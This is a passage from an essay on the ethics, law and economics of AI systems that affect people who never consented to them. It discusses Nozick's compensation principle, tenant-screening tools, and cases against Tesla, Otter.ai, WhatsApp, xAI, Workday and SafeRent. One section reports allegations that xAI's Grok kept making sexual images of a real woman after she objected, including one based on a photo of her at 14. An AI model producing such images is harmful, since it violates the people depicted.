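Simmons argues that continuing to live where you were born would not amount to consent even if emigration were safe, cheap and easy. He accepts that silence can express consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes a new date and asks for objections, the members agree by saying nothing, because they know what the question is, how to object and by when, and nobody will suffer much for objecting. People who simply go on living where they were born are not answering any such question. An applicant who has never heard of the screening vendor has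 not consented by silence in Simmons's sense either, since nobody has asked her whether she objects.

Lazar adds in *Lecture I* that staying confers authority only if there is a reasonable alternative, and a choice between two awful systems gives neither a right to rule. The argument from staying also rewards the wrong party, because a vacancy at a more careful landlord's building would give a landlord with a careless tool the right to use it on an applicant.

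One could also argue that non-users would have agreed if asked. Doctors reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient. They cannot ask her, waiting could kill her, and they have good grounds for thinking that she wants to live. But this reasoning doesn't cover a landlord who uses AI to screen applicants, because he can ask them when they apply.

Ronald Dworkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If people would have agreed to a rule because it is fair and useful, those qualities may be good reasons to adopt it, but the imagined agreement adds no further reason. Dietrich similarly argues that people's interest in having a state does not justify the state's power over them. In the rental market, it is also unclear what people would have agreed to. Applicants with good records might welcome a tool that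 puts them ahead, but those it confuses with someone else would not.

### Nozick's independents

Nozick, too, rejected tacit consent, which he said "isn't worth the paper it's not written on". But he tried to show that a private service could, without violating their rights, acquire power over people who never joined it. His argument is the closest in political philosophy to what a defender of adoption needs.

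Nozick starts with a world without government, where people may defend themselves and punish those who wrong them. Many of them hire protection agencies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reconstructs the argument, disputes between clients of the same agency are cheaper to settle than disputes between clients of different ones, so an agency becomes more valuable as it grows. Competing agencies also agree on courts and procedures to avoid fighting each other. Eventually one agency, or a network of them, dominates the territory. It gains power much as a popular platform does, through many people's separate decisions to sign up.

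A few people, whom Nozick calls independents, do not join and continue to judge and punish for themselves. Suppose an independent believes that one of the agency's clients stole his horse, and comes to punish the client. The agency wants to stop the independent, although he has never agreed to its rules.

The agency could let the independent punish someone and penalise him afterwards if that person was innocent, but by then the innocent person might be dead. Nozick therefore thinks the agency may step in first if the independent's way of establishing guilt is too likely to go wrong. He argues that it is wrong to punish someone without good grounds for believing him guilty, even if he is. People may therefore refuse to submit to unreliable methods of judgement, and may appoint an agency to enforce that refusal.

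In this argument, clients transfer only their own right to resist unreliable punishment. They do not consent on behalf of the independents, and the agency does not claim a special right on the grounds that most people have chosen it. Wide adoption explains why the agency alone is strong enough to enforce its clients' rights against everyone else, but its justification for doing so comes from those rights.

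The agency still owes the independent compensation, because he might have punished the right man. Nozick compares him to a driver with epilepsy who might never have an accident. Forbidding the driver to drive makes other people safer, but in a society that depends on cars he must pay for taxis. Nozick's *principle of compensation* requires people who forbid a merely risky activity for their own security to make up for the disadvantage they cause.

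The principle does not require compensation for every loss. A manufacturer barred from using a dangerous process is no worse placed than most people if he has other profitable methods, and nobody owes compensation to a man who is stopped from playing Russian roulette on others. The independents, however, may have used risky methods because they could not afford better ones. The agency can compensate them with free or cheap protection, and once it does, it has become a minimal state. The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard mocked this peaceful account of the state's origin in the title of his Mises Daily essay, *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*.

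### Can compensation replace consent?

Nozick's critics doubt that paying the independent makes it permissible to restrain him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem using a distinction from legal theory. Under a *property rule*, others need the right-holder's agreement, while under a *liability rule* they can override her choice if they compensate her for the loss. Nozick's argument requires that only a liability rule protect the independents' right to enforce justice, but later in the book he gives people a veto over the use of their labour and possessions. He also admits that allowing paid boundary crossings treats people as means.

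He could reply that some rights may be overridden if the holder is compensated. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. We think the hiker acted permissibly and should pay the owner. But the hiker was in danger and could not reach the owner to ask, whereas a landlord who wants to spend less time reading applications has no comparable excuse.

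The liability rule may also permit more than Nozick wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agency could then tax people without their agreement, as long as each received protection worth at least what they paid. An AI company could use the same reasoning to impose almost anything on non-users if it judged that they gained more than they lost.

Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensating people who have not consented cannot remedy the infringement of their procedural rights. If the protective agency's clients already have a right to stop unreliable punishment, it is hard to see what compensation adds. If they have no such right, they ought to leave non-clients alone. Nozick saw this dilemma and answered that a right to forbid something can be conditional on compensating those it restricts. This position is coherent, but his argument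 about procedure does not establish it. He needed to prove that people have a right to prevent punishment on weak evidence by force, and such punishment may be wrong without anyone having that right.

### What the rejected tenant could claim

If Nozick's principle survives these objections, it becomes relevant to tenant screening when so many landlords follow the same tool that an applicant cannot rent anywhere suitable. Like the driver with epilepsy, she poses a risk, because she may not pay the rent, and landlords who screen tenants make themselves safer by turning away people who might have paid. But a landlord who refuses her one flat has not stopped her from renting elsewhere, and Nozick would defend his right to choose. Losing her favourite flat would be like the manufacturer losing his best process, whereas being unable to rent at all would seriously disadvantage her compared with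 other people's normal situation.

The landlords could then compensate her in kind, as the agency compensates the independents. They could pay for a guarantee that covers her rent if she defaults, so that one of them would accept her. On Nozick's principle, people who want the extra security have to bear its cost, although many landlords would object that they bought the tool to avoid this expense.

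If the tool rejects her because it has mistaken someone else's criminal record for hers, his argument counts against the vendor. In his story, the outsider uses an unreliable method against the agency's clients, whereas here the vendor uses one against an outsider on its clients' behalf. A rejection is not a punishment, so her procedural claim is weaker than that of a man accused of stealing a horse. But his argument gives people no right to impose unreliable judgements on others just because they have hired a firm to make them.

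Compensation for such a mistake would have to leave her no worse off than if the vendor had not made it. Nozick tentatively assumes that the victim takes reasonable steps to limit the loss. If she spends three weeks in a hotel at $500 a week, but could reasonably have found a similar flat within one week, the vendor owes her $500.

She can collect this only if she discovers the mistake, and most renters do not know which company screened them. Nozick shows why that matters. Let *p* be the probability that a wrongdoer is caught, *G* the gain from the act, *C* the compensation, *D* the personal and social cost of being caught, and *E* the cost of the investigation and trial. Compensation is unlikely to deter when

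*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Suppose a vendor saves $2 a report by skipping a careful identity check, and this causes one wrongful rejection in every hundred reports. The vendor then saves $200 for each wrongful rejection. If only one victim in twenty finds out, the check is worth making only if the vendor loses more than $3,800 each time it is caught, after subtracting the $200 it saved. Paying $500 to each of the few who complain would be cheaper than making the check. Nozick accepts that penalties beyond compensation may be necessary in such cases.

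### Effects that need no consent

Singh suggests that, ideally, an action would require the consent of everyone it might harm. Taken literally, this would prevent ordinary competition. Nobody could open a bakery without permission from the baker across the street, and an employer could not hire the best candidate until the others agreed. If the case against adoption rested on this principle, it would rule out most economic activity as well as tenant screening.

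Simmons's definition supports a narrower requirement. Whether someone's consent is needed depends on what he has a claim to, and the size of his loss does not settle the question. An established baker controls his shop and his oven, but not where his customers buy their bread. A newcomer may win half of those customers without asking him. She may not smash his oven or falsely claim that his bread made people ill, even if he would lose no more money that way.

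Many other effects on people fall outside the requirement. Lazar notes that a woman can have power over a man because he loves her, but whom she loves is up to her. Stone and Mittelstadt say that a girl can choose her birthday dinner regardless of what her brother prefers. Likewise, a job applicant who uses a chatbot to write a better letter doesn't have to consult her rivals.

Everyday risks may not need individual consent either. Nozick discusses a proposal by Charles Fried that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks, because each gains the freedom to do the same. This consent is hypothetical, but it rests on an actual exchange, such as the one among drivers, who endanger one another and all get to drive. The proposal could cover driver assistance that is no more dangerous than an ordinary driver, though Nozick points out that children who die in accidents never receive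 the benefit. Tenant screening lacks this reciprocity, since applicants gain no similar power over landlords.

An applicant therefore cannot complain about a lack of consent when someone else offers more rent, or when a landlord reads an accurate report and prefers another tenant, although the law may forbid some of the landlord's reasons. The girls in Almendralejo clearly can complain, because nobody else has the right to decide whether to make sexual images of them. An applicant whom the vendor has confused with a criminal can also complain. The flat belongs to the landlord, but the vendor, like the newcomer who lies about the baker's bread, has told him something false about her.

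The hardest case is an applicant shut out of the whole market because every landlord follows the same vendor. A libertarian can say that permissible refusals remain permissible however many there are. Someone persuaded by Lazar's tank will answer that refusals, like litres of water, can be harmless individually and still do serious harm together. They disagree about whether the applicant has any claim to a place in the housing market beyond her claims against particular landlords. Consent theory cannot settle this, because it explains how people waive their claims but assumes which claims they have.

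## How have courts and regulators treated people who never agreed?

When someone like the rejected tenant sues, a court has to decide which claims they have. Companies rarely argue in court that their users' agreement binds everybody else. More often they say they only supplied a tool, and that whoever chose to use it is responsible. If a court accepts this, the non-user may have a claim against the driver, the meeting host or the landlord, but not against the company that built the system.

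### A contract binds only its parties

Contract law starts from *privity*, the rule that a contract creates rights and duties only for the people who made it. The US Supreme Court treated this as obvious in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). A grill operator had agreed to take any dispute with the restaurant chain to private arbitration. The Court held that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, could still sue over his dismissal because the agency had not signed the agreement.

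Waivers follow the same rule. A skier who signs a resort's waiver gives up his right to sue, but if the resort's snow-making equipment floods a neighbour's house, the neighbour can still sue. One exception is that someone who sues to enforce a contract she did not sign may have to accept its arbitration clause too, but she has connected herself to the contract by suing on it.

Privity also once prevented strangers to a contract from suing over its breach. In the English case *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver was hurt when his coach broke down, but he could not sue the contractor who had promised the Postmaster General to maintain it. American courts later abandoned this limit for dangerous products. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. In *Elmore v. American Motors*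 (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability for defective products to bystanders. It reasoned that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker. By that reasoning, a non-user's claim is stronger because she did not choose the AI system.

### A driver's choice and a bystander's death

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee had bought the car and accepted Tesla's terms, but the two victims had no agreement with the company.

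Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), jurors awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026.

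Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court does neither, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory award, or about $128 million on the sums above. The objections from the Chamber and the attorneys general concern how much a carmaker owes the public and how heavily a jury may punish it, and do not depend on anything the victims had agreed to.

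The verdict protects bystanders only through a liability rule, as described in the last section. Drivers may use Autopilot on public roads without asking the people they pass, and the company pays if a jury later finds that it contributed to a crash. Most of the award is punitive, so it goes well beyond compensating the victims. Nozick thought punishment beyond compensation might be necessary when compensation alone would not deter.

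### Recorded in someone else's meeting

Justin Brewer has never had an account with Otter.ai, whose AI notetaker joins video meetings and transcribes them. On 24 February 2025 he took part in a Zoom meeting where someone else used the notetaker. His lawyers allege in their *Class Action Complaint* (Wilson, Connors and colleagues, 2025) that Otter then used the conversation to train its speech-recognition models, under a policy that only account holders had accepted.

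Brewer's lawyers say the other participants could do little. If the host has no Otter account, the notetaker requests permission to join only from the host, and only the host can turn it off. If the host has linked an account, the notetaker may join without requesting anyone's permission. Otter can email participants in advance, but that setting is off by default. A rival service, Read.ai, lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording, so asking more people would not be technically difficult.

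Otter replied that it never starts a recording on its own. A representative told Gizmodo that users do, and that its terms make them responsible for obtaining permission. This arrangement is consistent with the theory of consent in one respect, since Otter accepts that the other people in the meeting have to agree. But it relies on users to ask them, and users may not know that they have to ask or, if the allegations are right, what the company does with the recording.

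In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims against Otter proceed under federal and California wiretapping law and an Illinois biometric data law. Otter had argued that it merely acted for the account holder or host. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because it allegedly kept and used the conversations for its own commercial purposes. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

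In deciding whether to dismiss the case, the judge assumed that the alleged facts were true. The ruling is therefore not a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper, although Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) presents it as one. Otter could still win by showing that it did not use the recordings in the way Brewer alleges. If his account holds up, the case depends on what the host's permission covers. A host who wants a transcript has given Otter a reason to process what people say, but training on the recordings benefits Otter, and the host has no authority to let Otter use the other participants' voices for that.

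The wiretapping claims also matter because these laws set fixed damages, and being recorded rarely causes a loss that someone can prove. O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* puts the damages at $5,000 per violation under the California law and the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day under the federal one. In July 2026, other plaintiffs sued Granola, alleging that its notetaker captures sound directly from a user's computer and never appears as a participant in the call, which may make the recording harder for people to notice.

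### Uploaded in someone else's address book

WhatsApp asks users for access to their phones' address books so that it can show them which of their friends are on the service. Those address books also contain the numbers of people who have never joined. In 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, WhatsApp's lead privacy regulator in the EU, fined the company €225 million, partly because it had not told those people what it did with their numbers.

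The Commission rejected WhatsApp's argument that it was a "processor" under EU data law, handling non-users' numbers on its users' behalf and not making the choices about them itself. It found that WhatsApp was a "controller", with its own duties to the people whose numbers it received, because it had designed the feature and decided how it worked. EU data law does not cover a person who keeps a private address book, so if the Commission had accepted the argument, non-users might have had nobody to hold responsible.

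The regulators also disagreed about how far the duty extended. WhatsApp turned each non-user's number into a shortened code that other numbers could share, and deleted the original. The Irish regulator first thought the codes were no longer personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, decided that they still were, because WhatsApp could combine them with other information it held. WhatsApp challenged the outcome in Irish and EU courts.

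The decision gave non-users a right to information, but the Commission was investigating transparency and did not rule that WhatsApp needed each non-user's consent before a friend could upload her number. That right seems enough if the company uses a number only to tell two friends that they have both joined. It would be a weak protection if the company also used the numbers to build profiles of people who had not joined.

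### Altered at someone else's request

In January 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexual images of real people at the request of users of the social network X. The writer Ashley St. Clair, one of the people depicted and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. According to KEYT, she alleges that Grok continued after she told it that she "did not consent", and that it undressed her in a photograph taken when she was 14.

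xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas the same day. It relied on its terms of service, which it said obliged her to bring any dispute there, and asked for $75,000. St. Clair answered, as Fortune (2026) reported, that the terms were irrelevant because she was suing over images other people had made of her, not over her own use of the platform. The latest development in Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) is her request on 30 April that the Texas court throw xAI's case out.

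Even if xAI wins, it will have shown only where she must sue, because a clause that chooses a court does not give anyone permission to make sexual images. Under xAI's argument, a woman who had never used its services could sue at home, but one who had an account for some other purpose would have to sue in Texas over what strangers did to her. The victim's adoption of the service would then protect the company, even though her use of it had nothing to do with the injury.

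xAI has had trouble enforcing the same kind of clause against a customer. Austin Skaggs, a Californian with a Grok account, brought privacy claims against the company, and it asked to move them to Texas. PPC Land reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused in 2026. She found that he had not had clear enough notice of the clause to agree to it. She did not rule on the privacy claims themselves, and St. Clair's situation may differ.

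Governments acted before the courts did. California's attorney general opened an inquiry and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, according to Hoodline (2026), and several countries moved to block Grok. Britain brought into force a law that makes it an offence to create a sexual image of an adult, or ask for one to be made, without that person's consent. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 had already made publishing such images a crime and given platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

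All three measures treat the depicted person's consent as decisive, as consent theory would also recommend for the girls in Almendralejo. They differ over who is responsible when that consent is missing. The British offence applies to the user who makes the request, whereas St. Clair wants to hold the company liable for building a system that granted it. Holding the company liable matters to victims who cannot identify the user, or who face so many users that suing each one would be pointless.

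### Rejected by someone else's software

Derek Mobley's case against Workday is the closest of these to the rejected tenant's, because it concerns a vendor whose customers chose its software to judge other people. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He created a login on Workday's platform, but only because the employers had chosen it and he had no other way to apply.

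Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. Federal law prohibits discrimination by an employer and "any agent" of an employer, and Workday argued that a software vendor was neither. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, even if software does the rejecting. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact is discrimination through a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent.

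She supported this with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and does not tell its customers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for rejecting applicants because of their race.

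Judge Lin also limited who counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthday and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the email service that delivers the rejections. This distinction is close to the one Stone and Mittelstadt draw between a tool and a new holder of power.

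Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its tools do not make hiring decisions, and that its customers "maintain full control". That is a good answer if recruiters really read the applications, but it may be less useful against the agency claim, because an agent by definition acts subject to someone else's control. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) considers the opposite defence, that employers cannot see inside Workday's software and so do not control it. Chang replies that the legal test is whether they have a *right* to control it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, check the results and overrule individual decisions, even if they seldom do.

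Chang also argues that because the words "any agent" are in the statute, the agency claim does not depend on the EEOC, which withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. The age claim may be more vulnerable, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately.

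In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over forty to join the age claim against Workday, after the company disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under that law a vendor is liable for its own part in a discriminatory decision, whether or not its customer is also liable. But no court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone. That will be difficult for outsiders to prove, and in June 2026 a judge let the company withhold its own bias tests as legally privileged, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

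Employers' decisions to adopt the software therefore do nearly the opposite of what the mandate claim requires. By handing over part of their hiring, employers may have made Workday answerable to applicants, but they gave it no right they lacked themselves. An employer may not reject people because of their race, so it cannot authorise a vendor to do so. Applicants could not be made to accept such discrimination in the small print either, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974) that workers cannot waive in advance their rights under the main job discrimination law.

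Tenants have got further than job applicants, but through a settlement. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who used a government voucher to help with rent, applied for a flat in 2021. The management company turned her down because of a score from SafeRent Solutions, a screening firm. When she offered references showing many years of on-time rent payments, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She had no agreement with SafeRent beyond applying for a flat whose managers used it.

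Louis and others sued, arguing that the score disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, which guaranteed much of the rent. Although SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions, a federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claim against it go ahead in 2023. Judge Lin later let the case against Workday go ahead too.

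SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a court approved the terms in November 2024. The company paid about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with housing vouchers unless independent experts had validated the model. This restriction probably helps more people than the money, because it covers applicants who never learned that SafeRent had scored them. But a settlement binds only the parties and creates no precedent, so another screening firm could keep using a similar score. SafeRent can also still score applicants without vouchers.

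### When one party's choice is enough

The law often lets one person's choice affect another without the other's permission, as in tenant screening. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs a job applicant's written permission before buying a background report on her, but a landlord can buy one on anyone who applies for a flat. Many landlords ask for a signature anyway, but Congress decided that their interest in knowing about an applicant was reason enough, provided that the screening company takes reasonable care over accuracy and the applicant can dispute mistakes.

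Recording law deals more directly with one person consenting for others. Federal wiretapping law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, whereas California requires everyone's agreement. O'Connell notes that one participant's consent is no defence under federal law when the recording serves a wrongful purpose. Brewer's federal claim survived because Judge Lee thought it plausible that the recording served such a purpose. If Otter had only produced a transcript for its customer, a federal claim would have been much harder to bring.

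Courts have also disagreed about businesses that let AI listen to their customers' calls. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient complained that her dentist's office hadn't told her it used a company whose AI system analysed her calls. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Inside Class Actions, the court found that the analysis fell within the federal law's exception for the ordinary course of business. But in California, Judge Susan Illston let a caller who had ordered pizza pursue claims against ConverseNow, the restaurant's AI vendor, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). She asked whether the vendor could use the calls for its own purposes, rather than treating it as an extension of the restaurant.

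These permissions came from legislatures, usually with conditions, and not from the number of users. But adoption can still influence the law indirectly, through standards that refer to normal practice. If courts judge the "ordinary course of business" by what most businesses do, AI analysis of phone calls becomes easier to defend as more businesses adopt it, even if no caller has ever agreed. The Chamber of Commerce makes a related argument for Tesla, that a jury should not penalise a carmaker for leaving out a feature that is not standard.

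American courts have long treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the two tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution it plainly ought to take.

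## Do adoption figures show what happens to other people?

Most tug owners did without radios, which showed that this suited them but not that it suited the people whose barges they towed. The evidence claim, that a system must do good because so many people use it, has the same weakness. Economists normally take a purchase as a sign of benefit because the buyer gives up money she could have spent elsewhere. If she pays $20 a month for a chatbot, it is presumably worth at least $20 to her, but we can't infer anything from this about its effect on her neighbour. Adoption is evidence about other people only if sales figures reflect how the product affects them or buyers consider those effects when they choose.

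### What sales figures leave out

Sales figures contain some information about how people affect one another. A product often sells better where more neighbours already have it, and economists can estimate the size of this effect. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) shows that such an estimate can be good enough to predict sales without revealing whether people are better off.

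Their example is mosquito nets in rural Kenya. A household might want a net more once its neighbours have them because it likes to do what they do, or because it fears that mosquitoes turned away from the neighbours' beds will come to its own. Sales rise under both explanations, but under the first each new net can add to the satisfaction of households that already have one, while under the second it makes households without one feel less safe.

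Let π be the share of people who buy. Other people's adoption adds α₁π to the value of buying and α₀π to the value of not buying. Each person compares the two options, so her choice depends only on the difference between them, and the data reveal only

α = α₁ − α₀.

Most models of demand set the value of not buying at zero. That is harmless when other people's purchases don't affect the value of not buying, but here they do.

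Suppose there are 100 people, α is 10, and a discount for some of them raises adoption from 40 to 60. The share of buyers rises by 0.2, so buying becomes more attractive relative to not buying by 10 × 0.2 = 2. The table gives three ways this change could have happened. It counts only the effect of other people's adoption on the 40 who were buying all along and the 40 who still do not buy. It leaves out the 20 who switched and any money the discount saved.

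| Effect on buyers and non-buyers | 40 existing buyers | 40 remaining non-buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ = 10, α₀ = 0 | +2 each | 0 | +80 |
| α₁ = 5, α₀ = −5 | +1 each | −1 each | 0 |
| α₁ = 0, α₀ = −10 | 0 | −2 each | −80 |

Demand looks the same in all three cases, so a company could not tell from its sales whether the spread of its product had made these 80 people better or worse off.

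The people who switched may have lost too. Suppose a woman who pays full price starts out valuing not buying at 10 and buying at 9. If wider adoption affects only buyers and raises the value of buying to 11, she buys and gains 1. If it affects only non-buyers, not buying falls to 8 while buying stays at 9, and she buys then as well. Her choice is free and sensible in both cases, but in the second she ends up 1 worse off than when fewer people had the product.

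Bhattacharya and colleagues can still put limits on the total effect if other people's adoption never makes buyers worse off or non-buyers better off. The limits grow further apart as people's choices influence one another more strongly and as adoption rises further. Sales are therefore least informative about welfare when a product has spread widely because people were copying or keeping up with one another.

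They applied the method to a hypothetical subsidy on mosquito nets for poorer households, using data from a pricing experiment in eleven Kenyan villages. Households earning too much to qualify could lose from the subsidy, but a calculation that ignores spillovers sets their loss at zero by definition. The same estimate of demand is consistent with either a gain or a loss for all households overall.

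The condition about buyers and non-buyers will not hold for every product. Medical research suggests that nets in fact protect neighbours by making malaria less common, so people who never buy one may gain. Other products could hurt everybody. If job applicants use chatbots to polish their letters, employers may find polished letters less impressive and plain ones careless. With α₁ at −10 and α₀ at −20, α is still 10 and demand still rises, but the 40 existing users lose 2 each and the 40 remaining non-users lose 4 each, a total loss of 240.

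Landlords' subscriptions to a screening tool are just as ambiguous. As screening spreads, the tool may improve because the vendor has more data, or landlords without it may be left with the applicants other buildings have turned away. More landlords would subscribe in both cases, but only in the first would this be a sign that the tool had become more useful to them.

Every household in the Kenyan experiment could at least have bought a net, but the rejected applicant has no comparable option. In the rental market, α₁ and α₀ describe only landlords with and without the tool, so neither includes her loss.

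### Products that users wish did not exist

Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest surveying people about what they believe, in order to separate the reasons behind their purchases. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used a different method, with money at stake. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to value TikTok or Instagram in three ways:

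- How much money would a student need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else carried on?
- How much would she need if the researchers were also asking the other participants at her university to deactivate?
- How much would she pay, or need to receive, for all the participants at her university to deactivate together, herself included?

The researchers told students that they would later draw an amount at random and make a student a real offer if her answers implied she would accept it. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a deal she wanted. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the average results for four weeks. A minus sign means students would pay to have the platform switched off.

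| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value to users while others carry on | $55 | $47 |
| Value to users when others are asked to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
| Value to users of having the platform on campus | −$24 | −$6 |
| The same, with non-users included | −$43 | −$9 |

By the usual measure of consumer benefit, TikTok was worth $55 to the average user. Yet the average user would also have paid $24 for nobody on campus to have it. Both can be true because staying off TikTok is much worse when everyone else is on it. If we take the averages at face value, being the only one without TikTok was $79 worse for a user than nobody on campus having it.

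Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, a market in which many people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it did not exist. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Non-users wanted the platforms gone even more. In the experiment, 83 per cent of them would have paid to have TikTok switched off on campus, and 56 per cent to have Instagram switched off.

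The share of users in the trap is less certain. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33 per cent said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the pattern reversed, with 46 per cent valuing it negatively and 57 per cent preferring a world without it. The answers need not match, because the valuations covered four weeks on one campus, while the direct question was about the whole world for good. Still, gaps this large are a reason to trust the general finding more than any exact share. The participants were also all students, to whom being left out of campus life may matter more than it would to older adults.

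The experiment did not find a trap with Maps, an app with no social side that the researchers included for comparison. Only 5 per cent of respondents would have preferred a world without it. Wide use of a product like that is probably a fair sign that users are glad it exists. It is weaker evidence about people nobody asked, such as those who live on a quiet street that a navigation app recommends as a short cut.

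Bursztyn and colleagues also expect the trap to catch more people as a platform grows. Early users typically want the product for itself, whereas later users increasingly join because staying away has become unpleasant. This is a problem for consumer sovereignty, which treats every purchase as a vote for the product, because later buyers in a growing market may be people who would prefer that the product didn't exist.

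The non-users in these experiments were harmed by being left out. No algorithm decided anything about the students who stayed off TikTok, and they could have joined at any time. A screening tool that confuses an applicant with a criminal harms her in a different way, and she cannot end that harm by buying the tool. The experiments do not measure how often such harm occurs. But if heavy use fails to show that a product benefits even its users, it is poor evidence of how the product affects non-users.

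### Parents who buy what they would ban

AI tools for schoolwork may create a similar trap. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium AI subscription, which normally costs $60. Parents named a price for each of four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their area were using AI. Again, real offers depended on the answers. The average price was about $11, or more than 60 per cent, higher when 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 per cent did.

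In the main experiment, 993 American parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. Roughly half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which students who had learned with GPT did nearly 20 per cent worse in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. This made parents far more pessimistic about AI's effect on students' skills but had almost no effect on how much they would pay.

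Reading about the lower scores did change what parents wanted for all students. The researchers asked parents whether they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that all learn as they had before. Among parents who had read only about the benefits, 44 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of those who had also read about the lower scores. Subscription counts would not have shown this change.

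Bursztyn and colleagues explain the results with a model resembling the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. A parent may think that AI weakens children's reasoning in the long run. But if other children use it, her own child's grades will look worse beside theirs, so she pays for her child to use it too. Her purchase then puts the same pressure on other families.

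Another explanation is that parents learn from each other. A parent might reason that if 80 per cent of families use something, it may well be good, which is the evidence claim on a small scale. The researchers tested this in two further experiments. In one, with 200 parents, support for a ban was about the same whether parents imagined 20 or 80 per cent of teenagers using AI. In the other, parents learned that either 40 or 80 per cent of teenagers in an earlier sample used it, and those who heard the higher figure did not rate the tools significantly better. The parents do not seem to have treated popularity as strong evidence that the tools were good, though the samples were fairly small and the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

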